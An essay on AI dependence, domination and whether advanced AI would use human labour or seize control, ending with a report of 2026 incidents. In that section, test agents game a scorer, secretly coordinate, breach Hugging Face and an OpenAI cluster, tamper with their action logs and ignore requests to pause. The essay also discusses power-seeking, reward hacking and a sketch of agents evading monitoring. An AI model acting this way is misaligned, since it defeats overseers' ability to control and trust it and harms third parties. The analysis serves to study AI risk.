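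If freedom is the absence of interference, Nadia is free unless the assistant deceives her or hides options she would want to know about. Pettit would also ask who controls the assistant. If it turns down advertising work because she told it to, and she can change her mind, it is like the friend with the key to the drinks cabinet. If the company that runs it can quietly change what she sees, the company has power over her even if it never uses that power. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even innocent-looking AI systems can dominate people, because basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems.

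The French writer Étienne de La Boétie would have asked why she doesn't just stop. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, he argued that a tyrant is one man with two hands, and that the rest of his power comes from the people who obey him. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without a fight. La Boétie thought people kept obeying mainly out of habit, although games and shows helped to keep them quiet, and many profited from the tyranny.

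Habit probably explains a good deal of Nadia's behaviour too, and his remedy would work for her. If she stopped using the assistant tomorrow, it would no longer run her life. Stopping would be harder if all her clients hired illustrators through assistants of their own, because they would still be using theirs. The remedy might fail completely against a superintelligence, because refusing to serve a ruler works only if the ruler needs servants, and a superintelligence might not need any.

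Nadia's consent does not settle the matter either. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society should usually let people make their own choices, partly because a person's choice is evidence that she finds it desirable, or at least bearable. He made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery, because they give up all future use of their freedom. Mill did not think that a principle of freedom could require people to be "free not to be free".

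Nadia has not done that, since she can cancel her subscription at any time. But she might gradually lose the contacts and confidence she would need to manage without the assistant, and a court could not undo that loss as it could void a contract. Mill's reasoning also suggests that the longer she stays, the weaker the evidence that she stays because she likes the assistant. Her staying was good evidence of that in the first month, but if leaving would now cost her half her income, she might stay even if she disliked it.

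The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished what people want from what they want to want. An unwilling addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't. A willing addict is pleased with his craving and would try to get it back if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he is doing what he wants to want. But his will is not free, since he would take the drug even if he wished he could stop. Nadia may be in the same position without realising it, because while she is content, nothing prompts her to find out whether she could give up the assistant.

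Frankfurt's theory helps less if the assistant has influenced what she wants to want. It may have steered her towards friends who live the same way and articles that praise them for it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People with what Elster called adaptive preferences have come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change, so their satisfaction may mean only that they have stopped wanting anything else. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to enjoy what is available, as an injured dancer might when she takes up teaching.

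Elster suggested that necessity has not shaped a wish if the person was free to do otherwise. Nadia says she prefers quiet evenings at home, but she may have started to prefer them after the invitations stopped. If her old friends invited her out again and she still stayed in, her preference would look more like her own. Her case is worse than the fox's in one respect, because nobody put the grapes out of his reach, whereas an assistant could turn down her invitations and also persuade her that parties are boring.

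These arguments are easy to abuse. Anyone who disapproves of how someone else lives can claim that the person's happiness is not genuine, and people have said this about nuns, soldiers and housewives. Outside influences shape everyone's tastes. Nadia might reasonably reply that her parents chose her school and her former boss chose her colleagues, and that the assistant has chosen better than either.

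### Dependence in a good life

Philosophers who write about care would add that there is nothing wrong with depending on others. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people begin life helpless, often end it that way, and learn to think for themselves only because others look after and correct them. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Feder Kittay drew on raising her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs constant care. She argued that theories that picture society as a group of independent equals leave out people like Sesha and their carers. Defenders of relational accounts of autonomy similarly hold that people need the right relationships to govern their own lives.

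On these views, Nadia's reliance on her assistant is not a loss in itself. A similar assistant might let someone who could not otherwise read or speak live independently. But the parents and teachers MacIntyre describes try to raise children who can eventually disagree with them. An assistant that made its user more dependent on it every year would be doing the opposite.

Jones describes the same difference in technology for older people. Many systems track how residents move around their homes and alert someone if they fall or change their routine. Jones's team at Swansea University worked with older people on a system that showed the information to the residents, through, for example, heat maps and AI-generated stories, so that they could interpret and discuss it. Both kinds of system might make residents safer, but the Swansea one leaves more of the decisions to them.

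Relational theorists disagree about whether someone who is content to let others run her life is autonomous. Marina Oshana argues that a person who willingly chooses subservience is not, because other people now make her decisions. Others think she is autonomous if she approves of her life after careful thought. Oshana's standard can't be the only measure of a good life, because Kittay's daughter, Sesha, could never meet it. Nadia could, though, so it is reasonable to ask what has happened to her ability to do so.

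### Exit, contest and endorsement

To judge whether Nadia is free, it is therefore more useful to ask whether she can leave, whether she can contest the assistant's decisions, and whether she would endorse how it has shaped her wishes than to ask whether she is happy or how much she depends on it, which are poor guides.

To be able to leave, she would need a cancel button, her contacts, records of her past work, and clients willing to deal with her directly. She could test this by working without the assistant for a month. She can leave if the result is an awkward week and some late invoices, but if she loses half her income, she can leave only in the sense that a tenant can leave a flat when there is nowhere else to rent. Kolodny, as Pettit reports, also thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But switching to another assistant would achieve little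 if the new one treated her the same way.

To contest the assistant's decisions, she would need to be able to see which invitations it had declined, find out why, and reverse those decisions. If the company had set the rules, someone there would have to answer her and change them if she was right. A feedback form that the company can ignore is not enough, and neither is a chatbot that only gives charming explanations. Being able to contest decisions matters most where people cannot leave, as with a tax office. Someone else can also contest decisions on a person's behalf, which is essential for people like Sesha. According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans accept that others who make common cause with a person can control power for her.

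Whether Nadia endorses the arrangement depends on how she would react if she knew how her wishes had come about. Suppose the assistant stopped passing on messages from an old friend because she used it less on days she saw him. If learning this would make her furious, her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her. If the assistant did so because she had asked it to keep him away after a bad quarrel, she might be grateful. To judge fairly, she would need accurate information and time to think without the assistant's help, perhaps with a friend it had not chosen.

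These tests can give different answers. Nadia might approve of everything the assistant had done and still be unable to leave, or she might easily leave a service that had manipulated her for years. Under a friendly superintelligence of the kind Sparrow describes, nobody could leave or effectively contest its decisions, so endorsement would be the only test people could still pass. But the AI could also influence what they wanted and what they knew about that influence, so their approval would be very weak evidence that they were free.

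## Would an advanced AI have any use for human labour?

Present AI systems need people because they cannot lay cables or replace burnt-out transformers themselves. It is much less clear whether a more advanced AI would still need human labour, or whether forcing people to work would be a sensible way to get it.

### Coulson's treadmills

Tim Coulson, a zoologist at the University of Oxford, expects AI to domesticate people roughly as people domesticated farm animals. Hohmann's *Oxford University professor predicts AI will 'enslave humanity like animals'* reprints the Express newspaper's report of the idea, which Coulson set out in the magazine The European. He expects people first to rely on AI for dull everyday tasks. The AI then starts asking them to do things it can't do itself, and eventually gives them orders. He thinks it would be "daft" for AI to wipe people out while it still needs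 them.

Coulson made headlines by suggesting that people might end up on treadmills, rowing machines and exercise bikes wired to the grid, helping to power data centres. He compared this to *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humans as batteries.

A reasonably fit adult can sustain about 100 watts on an exercise bike, enough to power one incandescent light bulb. Colossus 2, which the research organisation Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Powering it would take about 9.5 million people pedalling at once. Keeping it running around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take about 28 million, roughly the entire population of Australia.

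People pedalling generators would also have to eat, and muscles turn only about a quarter of the energy in food into movement. An eight-hour shift at 100 watts yields 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth eight cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The cyclist would need something like 4,000 kilocalories a day. If the machines burned that food in an ordinary power station instead, they would get about twice as much electricity. Two square metres of solar panel in a sunny place would produce about as much as burning the food, and would not need guards.

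UnHerd's *Ruled by AI* (2019) made a similar complaint about the film, arguing that such brilliant machines could have found a more reliable power source than humans, who tend to rebel. The column argued that AI instead depends on people for the data it learns from. That dependence may be weakening, because developers now also train models on text that other models wrote and on problems whose answers a program can check.

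### Work that AI cannot yet do

Coulson has a better argument than the one about treadmills. He points out that AI relies on people to service its data centres, maintain the energy supply and build new machines. Butler made the same argument from mutual need.

Stock imagines that a "middling" AI that wanted servants would have people build power stations, make memory and advanced chips, and mine rare earth minerals, a job he thinks would be too messy for robots. It would also let them believe the whole thing was their idea. He observes that people are already doing all of this, and cheaply.

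But people who build data centres are not necessarily serving AI. Companies build them because they expect customers to pay for what the machines do, and they could cancel the next one if the customers disappeared. A farmer who works hard to feed his pigs is not under their control either. He does it because he expects to make money from them, and he will stop if the price of pork collapses. Stock's example does show that an AI could get an enormous amount of human labour without coercing anyone, but not that the AI has any influence over whether people do the work.

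Coulson's comparison with farm animals has a related weakness. Farmers who domesticate animals decide which ones breed, and for now people make that choice about AI. The philosopher Maarten Boudry uses dogs to make this point in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a talk for the Foresight Institute. He was answering Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between developers already acts on AI systems as a kind of natural selection. Boudry's opponents worry that this will give AI the survival and dominance drives of evolved animals. He replies that people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and might shape AI in the same way. However, breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and a clever AI would be much better than a dog at behaving well only when watched.

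The second step in Coulson's story, in which AI asks people to do what it can't, has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a safety test in which the model, with some help from the testers, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents find people and book them for errands. Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services there and found that the agents mostly offered work publicizing AI start-ups. These are ordinary jobs, except that the customer is an AI agent. The agent spends money that a person or company gave it, and the worker can turn the job down.

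Robots could eventually make such hiring unnecessary. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Most are arms that repeat set movements in a space that engineers have arranged for them. Robots shaped like people are newer, and in 2025 some made by the American company Figure were loading sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Loading sheet metal is far easier than finding a leaking pipe behind a rack of servers. If an AI lost all its human technicians tomorrow, its data centres would soon start to fail.

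### Comparative advantage

Human labour might still have value even if robots improve until AI can do every job better than any person. The well-known economic argument for this is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out two centuries ago to explain trade between countries.

The reason is comparative advantage. Every person and every AI has a comparative advantage in whatever they do least badly relative to the other things they could be doing. *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* gives the example of someone who is worse than everybody else at everything, but slightly less bad at drawing portraits, so portraits are that person's comparative advantage.

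Suppose an AI and a person can each make two goods, A and B:

| | Output of A in an hour | Output of B in an hour | Cost of making one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 A |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 A |

The AI is a thousand times better than the person at making A and two hundred times better at making B. But whenever it makes one B, it gives up the 10 A it could have made in the same time, while the person gives up only 2 A. So they can both gain by trading at a rate between those figures, such as 5 A for one B. The person spends an hour making half a B and trades it for 2.5 A, instead of the 1 A she could have made herself. The AI gets half a B for 2.5 A instead of giving up 5 A to make it, so it would want to trade with her.

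### The cost of keeping a worker

The example leaves out the food, land, water and energy the person needs to stay alive, which the AI may be able to use too. If the resources that keep her alive for an hour could run the AI for an hour, the AI gives up 1,000 A by keeping her and gets half a B, which is worth 5 A to it. On these numbers, she is worth keeping only if the resources she uses in an hour would run the AI for less than 18 seconds.

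*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of trade between a person and an AI, using joules to measure the energy each needs. The person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. Both gain if the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. She gets two hamburgers for the energy she would have needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI could take her 10,000 joules, it could make 500 cat videos with them instead of getting one from her.

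In practice, land may be the resource that matters most. There are roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person alive. A solar farm of that size, producing a modest ten watts per square metre averaged over day and night, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for about ten large AI chips. Whether ten chips could do more than a person would depend on the job and on how good AI had become. At present, for example, a plumber would be far better at plumbing. Food might also become much cheaper to produce, so human workers would not need to produce as much to be worth feeding. A body needs only about 120 watts of food energy, and feeding it takes so much land mostly because crops capture sunlight inefficiently.

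Horses must still have had a comparative advantage at something when engines arrived, but that did not make them worth feeding. Manufacturers could also build engines far faster than breeders could raise horses. Simple examples of comparative advantage leave this out because the number of workers in them is fixed. Developers could likewise make as many copies of a successful AI as they had chips to run.

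Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, used the point in a 2024 essay to explain why he thinks it wouldn't leave us sunlight just because it could easily spare it. He was replying to people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room, an idea close to Stock's suggestion that AI would prefer space. Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth intercepts about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us. But Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, won't give you $77, even though that is the same fraction of his $170 billion.

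Yudkowsky says that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could buy the sunlight instead. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his point that it does not imply that the Earth can produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could. He adds that Europeans took Native Americans' land rather than trading with them peacefully, because Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have no lasting need for people.

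The comparison with Arnault is weaker than it seems, because although he turns down strangers, he presumably spends far more than $77 on things he cares about only slightly. A superintelligence that cared about people even a little might likewise leave the gap in its collectors. The argument about trade is stronger, because it shows that a superintelligence that did not care about people at all would be unlikely to keep them for their work.

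### What the defenders of human labour reply

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that human work will keep its value even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Tabarrok argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so the two can specialise and trade, which makes people more productive. Tabarrok also expects people to own the AI systems and to spend some of their gains on things other people make. So many readers asked about horses that Tabarrok wrote a separate reply, *What About The Horses?* (2025).

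Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own machines, retrain for other work and buy one another's services. Some people will probably always pay for a live concert or a handmade bowl, even if a machine could produce a better one. But Tabarrok concedes that his argument is "not a mathematical deduction". It relies on history, and on assumptions about how productive people will be and what they will want to buy.

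Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, built an online tool to show that people and AI could produce more together even if AI were better at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts this result but argues that the market wage could still be too low to live on, so comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat". Krier agrees that people would need more than comparative advantage to flourish.

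These replies are mainly about an economy that people still run, where falling wages are a danger even if no machine wants to harm anyone. They are much less reassuring about an AI that has taken control. If people no longer owned the AI systems, they would have no gains to spend on one another's concerts and pottery, and the AI would want such things only if it happened to care about them. The AI might not even have to trade, since, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, nobody needs to pay people whom they can force to work or whose resources they can take.

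### When does force pay?

Human slaveholders faced a similar choice between paying workers and forcing them. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that force becomes attractive when land is plentiful and workers are scarce. If a peasant can leave and farm empty land, nobody can hire him for less than he could earn there, so a landowner gains little from employing him. Landowners therefore have a motive to stop peasants from leaving. Domar thought this helped to explain why Russia tied its peasants to the land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when there was plenty of empty territory they could flee to.

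A motive is not enough, though. Workers also became scarce in England after the Black Death, but serfdom still disappeared there. Domar recognised that landowners needed a government able and willing to bring back workers who left. The question for an AI is whether it could ever get such power.

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), by the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea, distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Fear of pain can make people dig or carry faster, but it is much less useful for careful work. Frightened and resentful people make mistakes, sometimes on purpose, and a master may struggle to tell sabotage from bad luck. Fenoaltea argued that this was why masters drove some slaves with the whip but offered others rewards, including the hope of freedom.

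Digging and carrying are the jobs for which machines are already most useful, which is a problem for a suggestion by Damian Reilly, a columnist for The Spectator. He thinks a superintelligence might work out that people, unlike machines, will labour incredibly hard to avoid terrible pain. But an AI would be more likely to need people for delicate repairs, where a technician who hated it could leave a connector slightly loose so that the server failed a month later.

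AI could make supervision easier. A program could watch every technician through a camera and compare each movement with thousands of earlier repairs, which no human overseer could do. That would weaken Fenoaltea's objection. However, an AI that understood a repair well enough to spot bad work from a video would already have much of the knowledge needed to do the repair itself, and would mainly lack good enough robotic hands.

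Force would also save very little if the AI was already rich. In the earlier example, the AI pays the person 2.5 A for an hour's work, so forcing her to work unpaid could save it at most 2.5 A, even if it didn't feed her. The AI makes that much in nine seconds, so paying her would be cheaper if guarding her took more than nine seconds of its time each hour.

An AI might have more use for forced labour while it cannot do physical work itself. If a few thousand people are the only ones who can repair the machines that make advanced chips, an AI that depends on those machines needs these people badly. They could demand enormous wages or refuse to work, much like Domar's peasants when there was free land nearby. An AI with hostile aims might then have a strong motive to use force. But these workers could also do it the most damage by stopping work, and it would have no robots to make them continue.

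Once robots can do everything, a superintelligence with an army of them might find it easy to make people work, but it would have little for them to do. It might ignore people, take the land and energy they need, or keep them for some reason unrelated to work. Reilly imagines people surviving as entertainment, like his children's hamster.

Forced labour would be most plausible while robots can do some jobs but not others, since they are unlikely to master every job at once. A drone can patrol a fence without being able to fix a machine that makes chips. If robots became good guards years before they became good technicians, an AI that had already taken control might briefly have a use for human workers and be able to stop them from leaving, though it would still have to trust them with the repairs.

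## Could AI systems take control against people's will?

An AI that forced people to work, or kept them as pets, would first have to take control of them. Most arguments that this could happen have five steps:

1. Developers will build AI agents that are capable enough to take control.
2. Some of those agents will have aims that nobody intended.
3. Power helps with almost any aim, so some of them will try to get it.
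4. They could succeed.
5. People would then lose their own power and be unable to win it back.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a careful version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns highly capable systems that make plans, act on them, and understand the world well enough to predict what power over people would let them do. He estimated how likely each step in his version was if the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results. The conclusion of such an argument can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If each of the five steps above had a four-in-five chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three.

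Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, reached a firmer conclusion in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* (2024). He argues that it is practically possible to build an AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that somebody will do it because rivals cannot count on one another to hold back. He expects some of these systems to be misaligned, because alignment is difficult and many developers will try to build them. A misaligned system would then try to disempower humanity, he argues, because doing so would help with so many misaligned aims. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain still, and expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone.

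Part of the disagreement is about how many chances there will be for something to go wrong. Suppose each of a hundred capable AI systems has a one per cent chance of having dangerous aims. If the chances are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that all hundred systems are safe. Real systems would not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods. The safe systems might also stop a dangerous one.

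Some critics reject the first step. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no machine could ever have general intelligence. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on AI, take it seriously. But Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that several AI systems, each better than people at something different, might manage a takeover together even if no single machine could do everything.

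### Where unwanted aims could come from

Developers shape an AI's aims through training rather than programming them directly. They give a model a huge number of tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. This process rewards attempts that only look good to the scorer as much as those that are good. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a program in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

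Yudkowsky and Soares think better scoring would not solve the problem. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods are full of energy, but people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides practically none. Training might likewise give an AI a preference for something that merely tended to accompany high scores. Nobody would know what it was until the AI could get it without scoring well. The comparison has limits, because natural selection cannot look ahead, while developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they find.

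Boudry's comparison with dog breeding relies on this difference. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more an intelligent breeder decides what reproduces, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness of wild animals. Competition between AI companies is ruthless, but it may favour obedience because customers want obedient products.

In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry responds to a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three distinguish breeding, where people control which AI systems get copied, from an ecosystem, where AI systems spread in the open without human control. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it was as intelligent as people. Germs, which have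 no intelligence, are an obvious precedent. Boudry notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. He agrees that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", but thinks this is further off than the paper suggests.

Boudry gives a good reason not to expect an AI to have a wolf's temperament, but the takeover argument does not require one. A well-bred sheepdog has no ambition to rule sheep, but it controls where they go because its job requires it.

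Another objection is that language models have made alignment easier. They learn from human writing and usually understand what an instruction means, so an agent told to cut the phone bill would know to keep the customer helpline open. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, whom Bales mentions, think that systems built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. But an agent can understand what its users want and still do something else if training has rewarded that other behavior.

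### Why would it want power?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can work out that it won't deliver the coffee otherwise, even if it doesn't fear death. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals might all try to get them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

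Many people suspect that the idea of AI seizing control projects human psychology onto machines. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, suggests that we imagine AI rebelling because we attribute to it emotions and drives that machines lack. People do see rebellious machines where there are none. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the aviation agency linked its trouble to the installation of a router, the bank reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

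The charge is fair against Čapek's robots but less fair against Russell's. A chess program doesn't need to feel ambition to take its opponent's queen. Cashmore also accepts that an unfeeling AI could develop a tendency to preserve itself if it rewrote its own code to compete for resources. Some philosophers reply that nothing can really have a goal unless it "gives a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase, and that giving a damn may require a body and a social life. Bales thinks this argument deserves some weight. But a program that reliably acts as if it had a goal might be just as dangerous.

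A more damaging objection is that most aims do not require much power. Bales compares two programs that trade stocks. One must assess within a minute whether a particular trade is a good idea, and controlling the world's armies would not help it do that. The other must make as much money as possible, for ever, by any means. More power would always help it, as would preventing anyone from interfering. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped, and considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals.

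Whether AI systems could take control against people's will may depend on what customers buy. A business that now pays for an agent to book trains might pay far more for one that could run its whole sales department for five years. Longer and vaguer jobs give an agent more room to seek a larger budget, more access or fewer people checking its work. But an agent could seek a larger budget without seeking total control. Many ambitious people never try to seize power, partly because they would probably fail.

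### Could it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a contest with a superintelligence to a game of chess against a top program. You can't predict which moves will beat you, or you would avoid them, but you can be sure you will lose. So their argument doesn't depend on anyone being able to describe exactly how an AI would seize power.

Chess gives both sides the same pieces, though. If the program had to start without its queen and both rooks, a good club player would probably win. An AI would begin with no territory, no army and no legal right to its own hardware, while people would have all three.

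Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power, and that AI will probably transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and would want to see an AI do well at less important jobs before putting it in charge of anything important. A tendency to grab resources should show up in those earlier jobs. A misaligned AI that went undetected would still have to get past audits, access limits and people with AI tools of their own.

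A probation period would stop a clumsy AI, but one that was clever enough might behave perfectly until it got the important job. Competition could also shorten the probation, because a bank that tests an AI for three years may lose its customers to a bank that tests for three months. If an AI earns enough trust that people hand over control of the power grid, it does not need to take the grid by force.

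Other AI systems might defend us. Guns gave the first armies that had them a great advantage, but a much smaller one once everyone else had guns too. Similarly, an AI that could have conquered the world of 2020 might achieve very little in a world full of equally intelligent systems, provided those systems sided with us.

### From AI's gain to our loss

If AI systems became very powerful, people would not necessarily lose anything. Bales distinguishes between power as the ability to do things and power over people. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more able to do things, and her patients can also do more because they live longer. Power over people, however, requires some people to be subject to it. Instrumental convergence suggests only that AI systems will seek the ability to do things, so the argument needs a further reason to expect them to take ours away.

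Bales suggests that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to prevent them from switching it off. Or it might use up land, energy and materials that people need, without giving anyone an order.

He also distinguishes three kinds of loss. People could come under the illegitimate power of AI, which he calls domination. They could lose the ability to get food, make friends and build a good life, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity could lose its influence over the future of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. One can happen without the others. For example, if AI systems took over the rest of the galaxy and left us the Earth, people might live very well here and still have no say in almost everything that happened. He thinks large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most likely if AI systems have broadly scoped goals.

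An AI would have both the means and a reason to control people only if its abilities fell within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not do it. A much stronger one might not try, because it would not need human workers and human enemies could not threaten it. It could still have a reason to take resources, such as the land people live on, however capable it became.

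An AI might also prefer a deal to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two sides can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose that people and an AI compete for 100 units of resources, that the AI would win a war nine times out of ten, and that a war would use up 10 units from each side. The AI can expect 80 units from fighting (90 minus 10) and people can expect nothing (10 minus 10). Any settlement that gives the AI between 80 and 100 units is therefore better for both.

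The people in this example avoid a war but end up with at most a fifth of the resources. If they wrongly think they have an even chance of winning, they expect 40 units from fighting and will not settle for less. The AI still insists on 80, and the two demands add up to more than the 100 units available. The other problem Fearon identifies is that a side that is getting stronger cannot credibly promise to honour a deal later. People who expected the AI to be unbeatable next year would have a reason to shut it down now, and the AI would have a reason to act before they did.

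People might find it harder to recover from defeat by an AI than from human tyranny. Human tyrannies end because tyrants die, deputies betray them and soldiers go unpaid. An AI would not grow old, and it could use copies of itself as deputies. La Boétie's remedy, refusing to serve, would work only while the AI needed people to run power stations and make chips.

Bales concludes that if an AI were radically more capable than people and had unlimited ambitions, the case for expecting people to lose their power would be fairly strong. He thinks the arguments for expecting such an AI are speculative, and he is sceptical of takeover.

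### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

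Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Without being told to by any human, roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

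Their apparent motive was to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read a paper suggesting that the automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

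Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and OpenAI also describes the search for solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence about motive than Hugging Face did, since they could read the written reasoning of about 1,300 agents as well as their messages. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acts. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

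The agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring did not detect unusual activity until 19 July, about a week after the main attack. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

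The incident is strong evidence for the second step of the argument. It is also a problem for Boudry, because the cheating arose while OpenAI was acting as the breeder, not after a system had gone feral. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. But OpenAI could still respond as a breeder would to a dangerous dog, and it quarantined the model and changed how it trains others.

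Some agents understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and risky in its reasoning, then added, "Yet goal solution." A second hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI had not set these agents up as a team, yet some of them risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This should worry anyone who hopes that AI systems will keep one another in check. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The others did not always work well together. OpenAI reports that they got in the way of one another's work and that some ignored requests to pause.

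The agents did not show any lasting wish to rule. Many tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, but they did so to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

His fellow investigator, Ajeya Cotra, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. In those earlier cases, single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit the company's newer models and weaken its monitoring while the staff handed over more of their work.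 Eventually they might control the company, at a time when governments and armies depended on its systems.

One reader replied that the agents may just have been trying hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This is probably true but not very reassuring, because the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on any other motive. A better reason for doubt is that Cotra's remaining steps are much harder than the ones the agents took. The agents would have to stay hidden for months from people who now know what to look for, and persuade each new model to join them. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that OpenAI was running these agents with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how well proper controls would work.

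The July attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six. The models had been told to break into a target and assured that everything was simulated, but an outside supplier had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. This makes the cases weaker evidence of misaligned aims. According to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, the three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real.

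OpenAI is also reportedly behind schedule with a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company has not confirmed that any delay is related to the incidents. If a delay is related to them, that is some evidence against Dung's view that competition will keep developers from holding back, although a company can delay a model and still build it.

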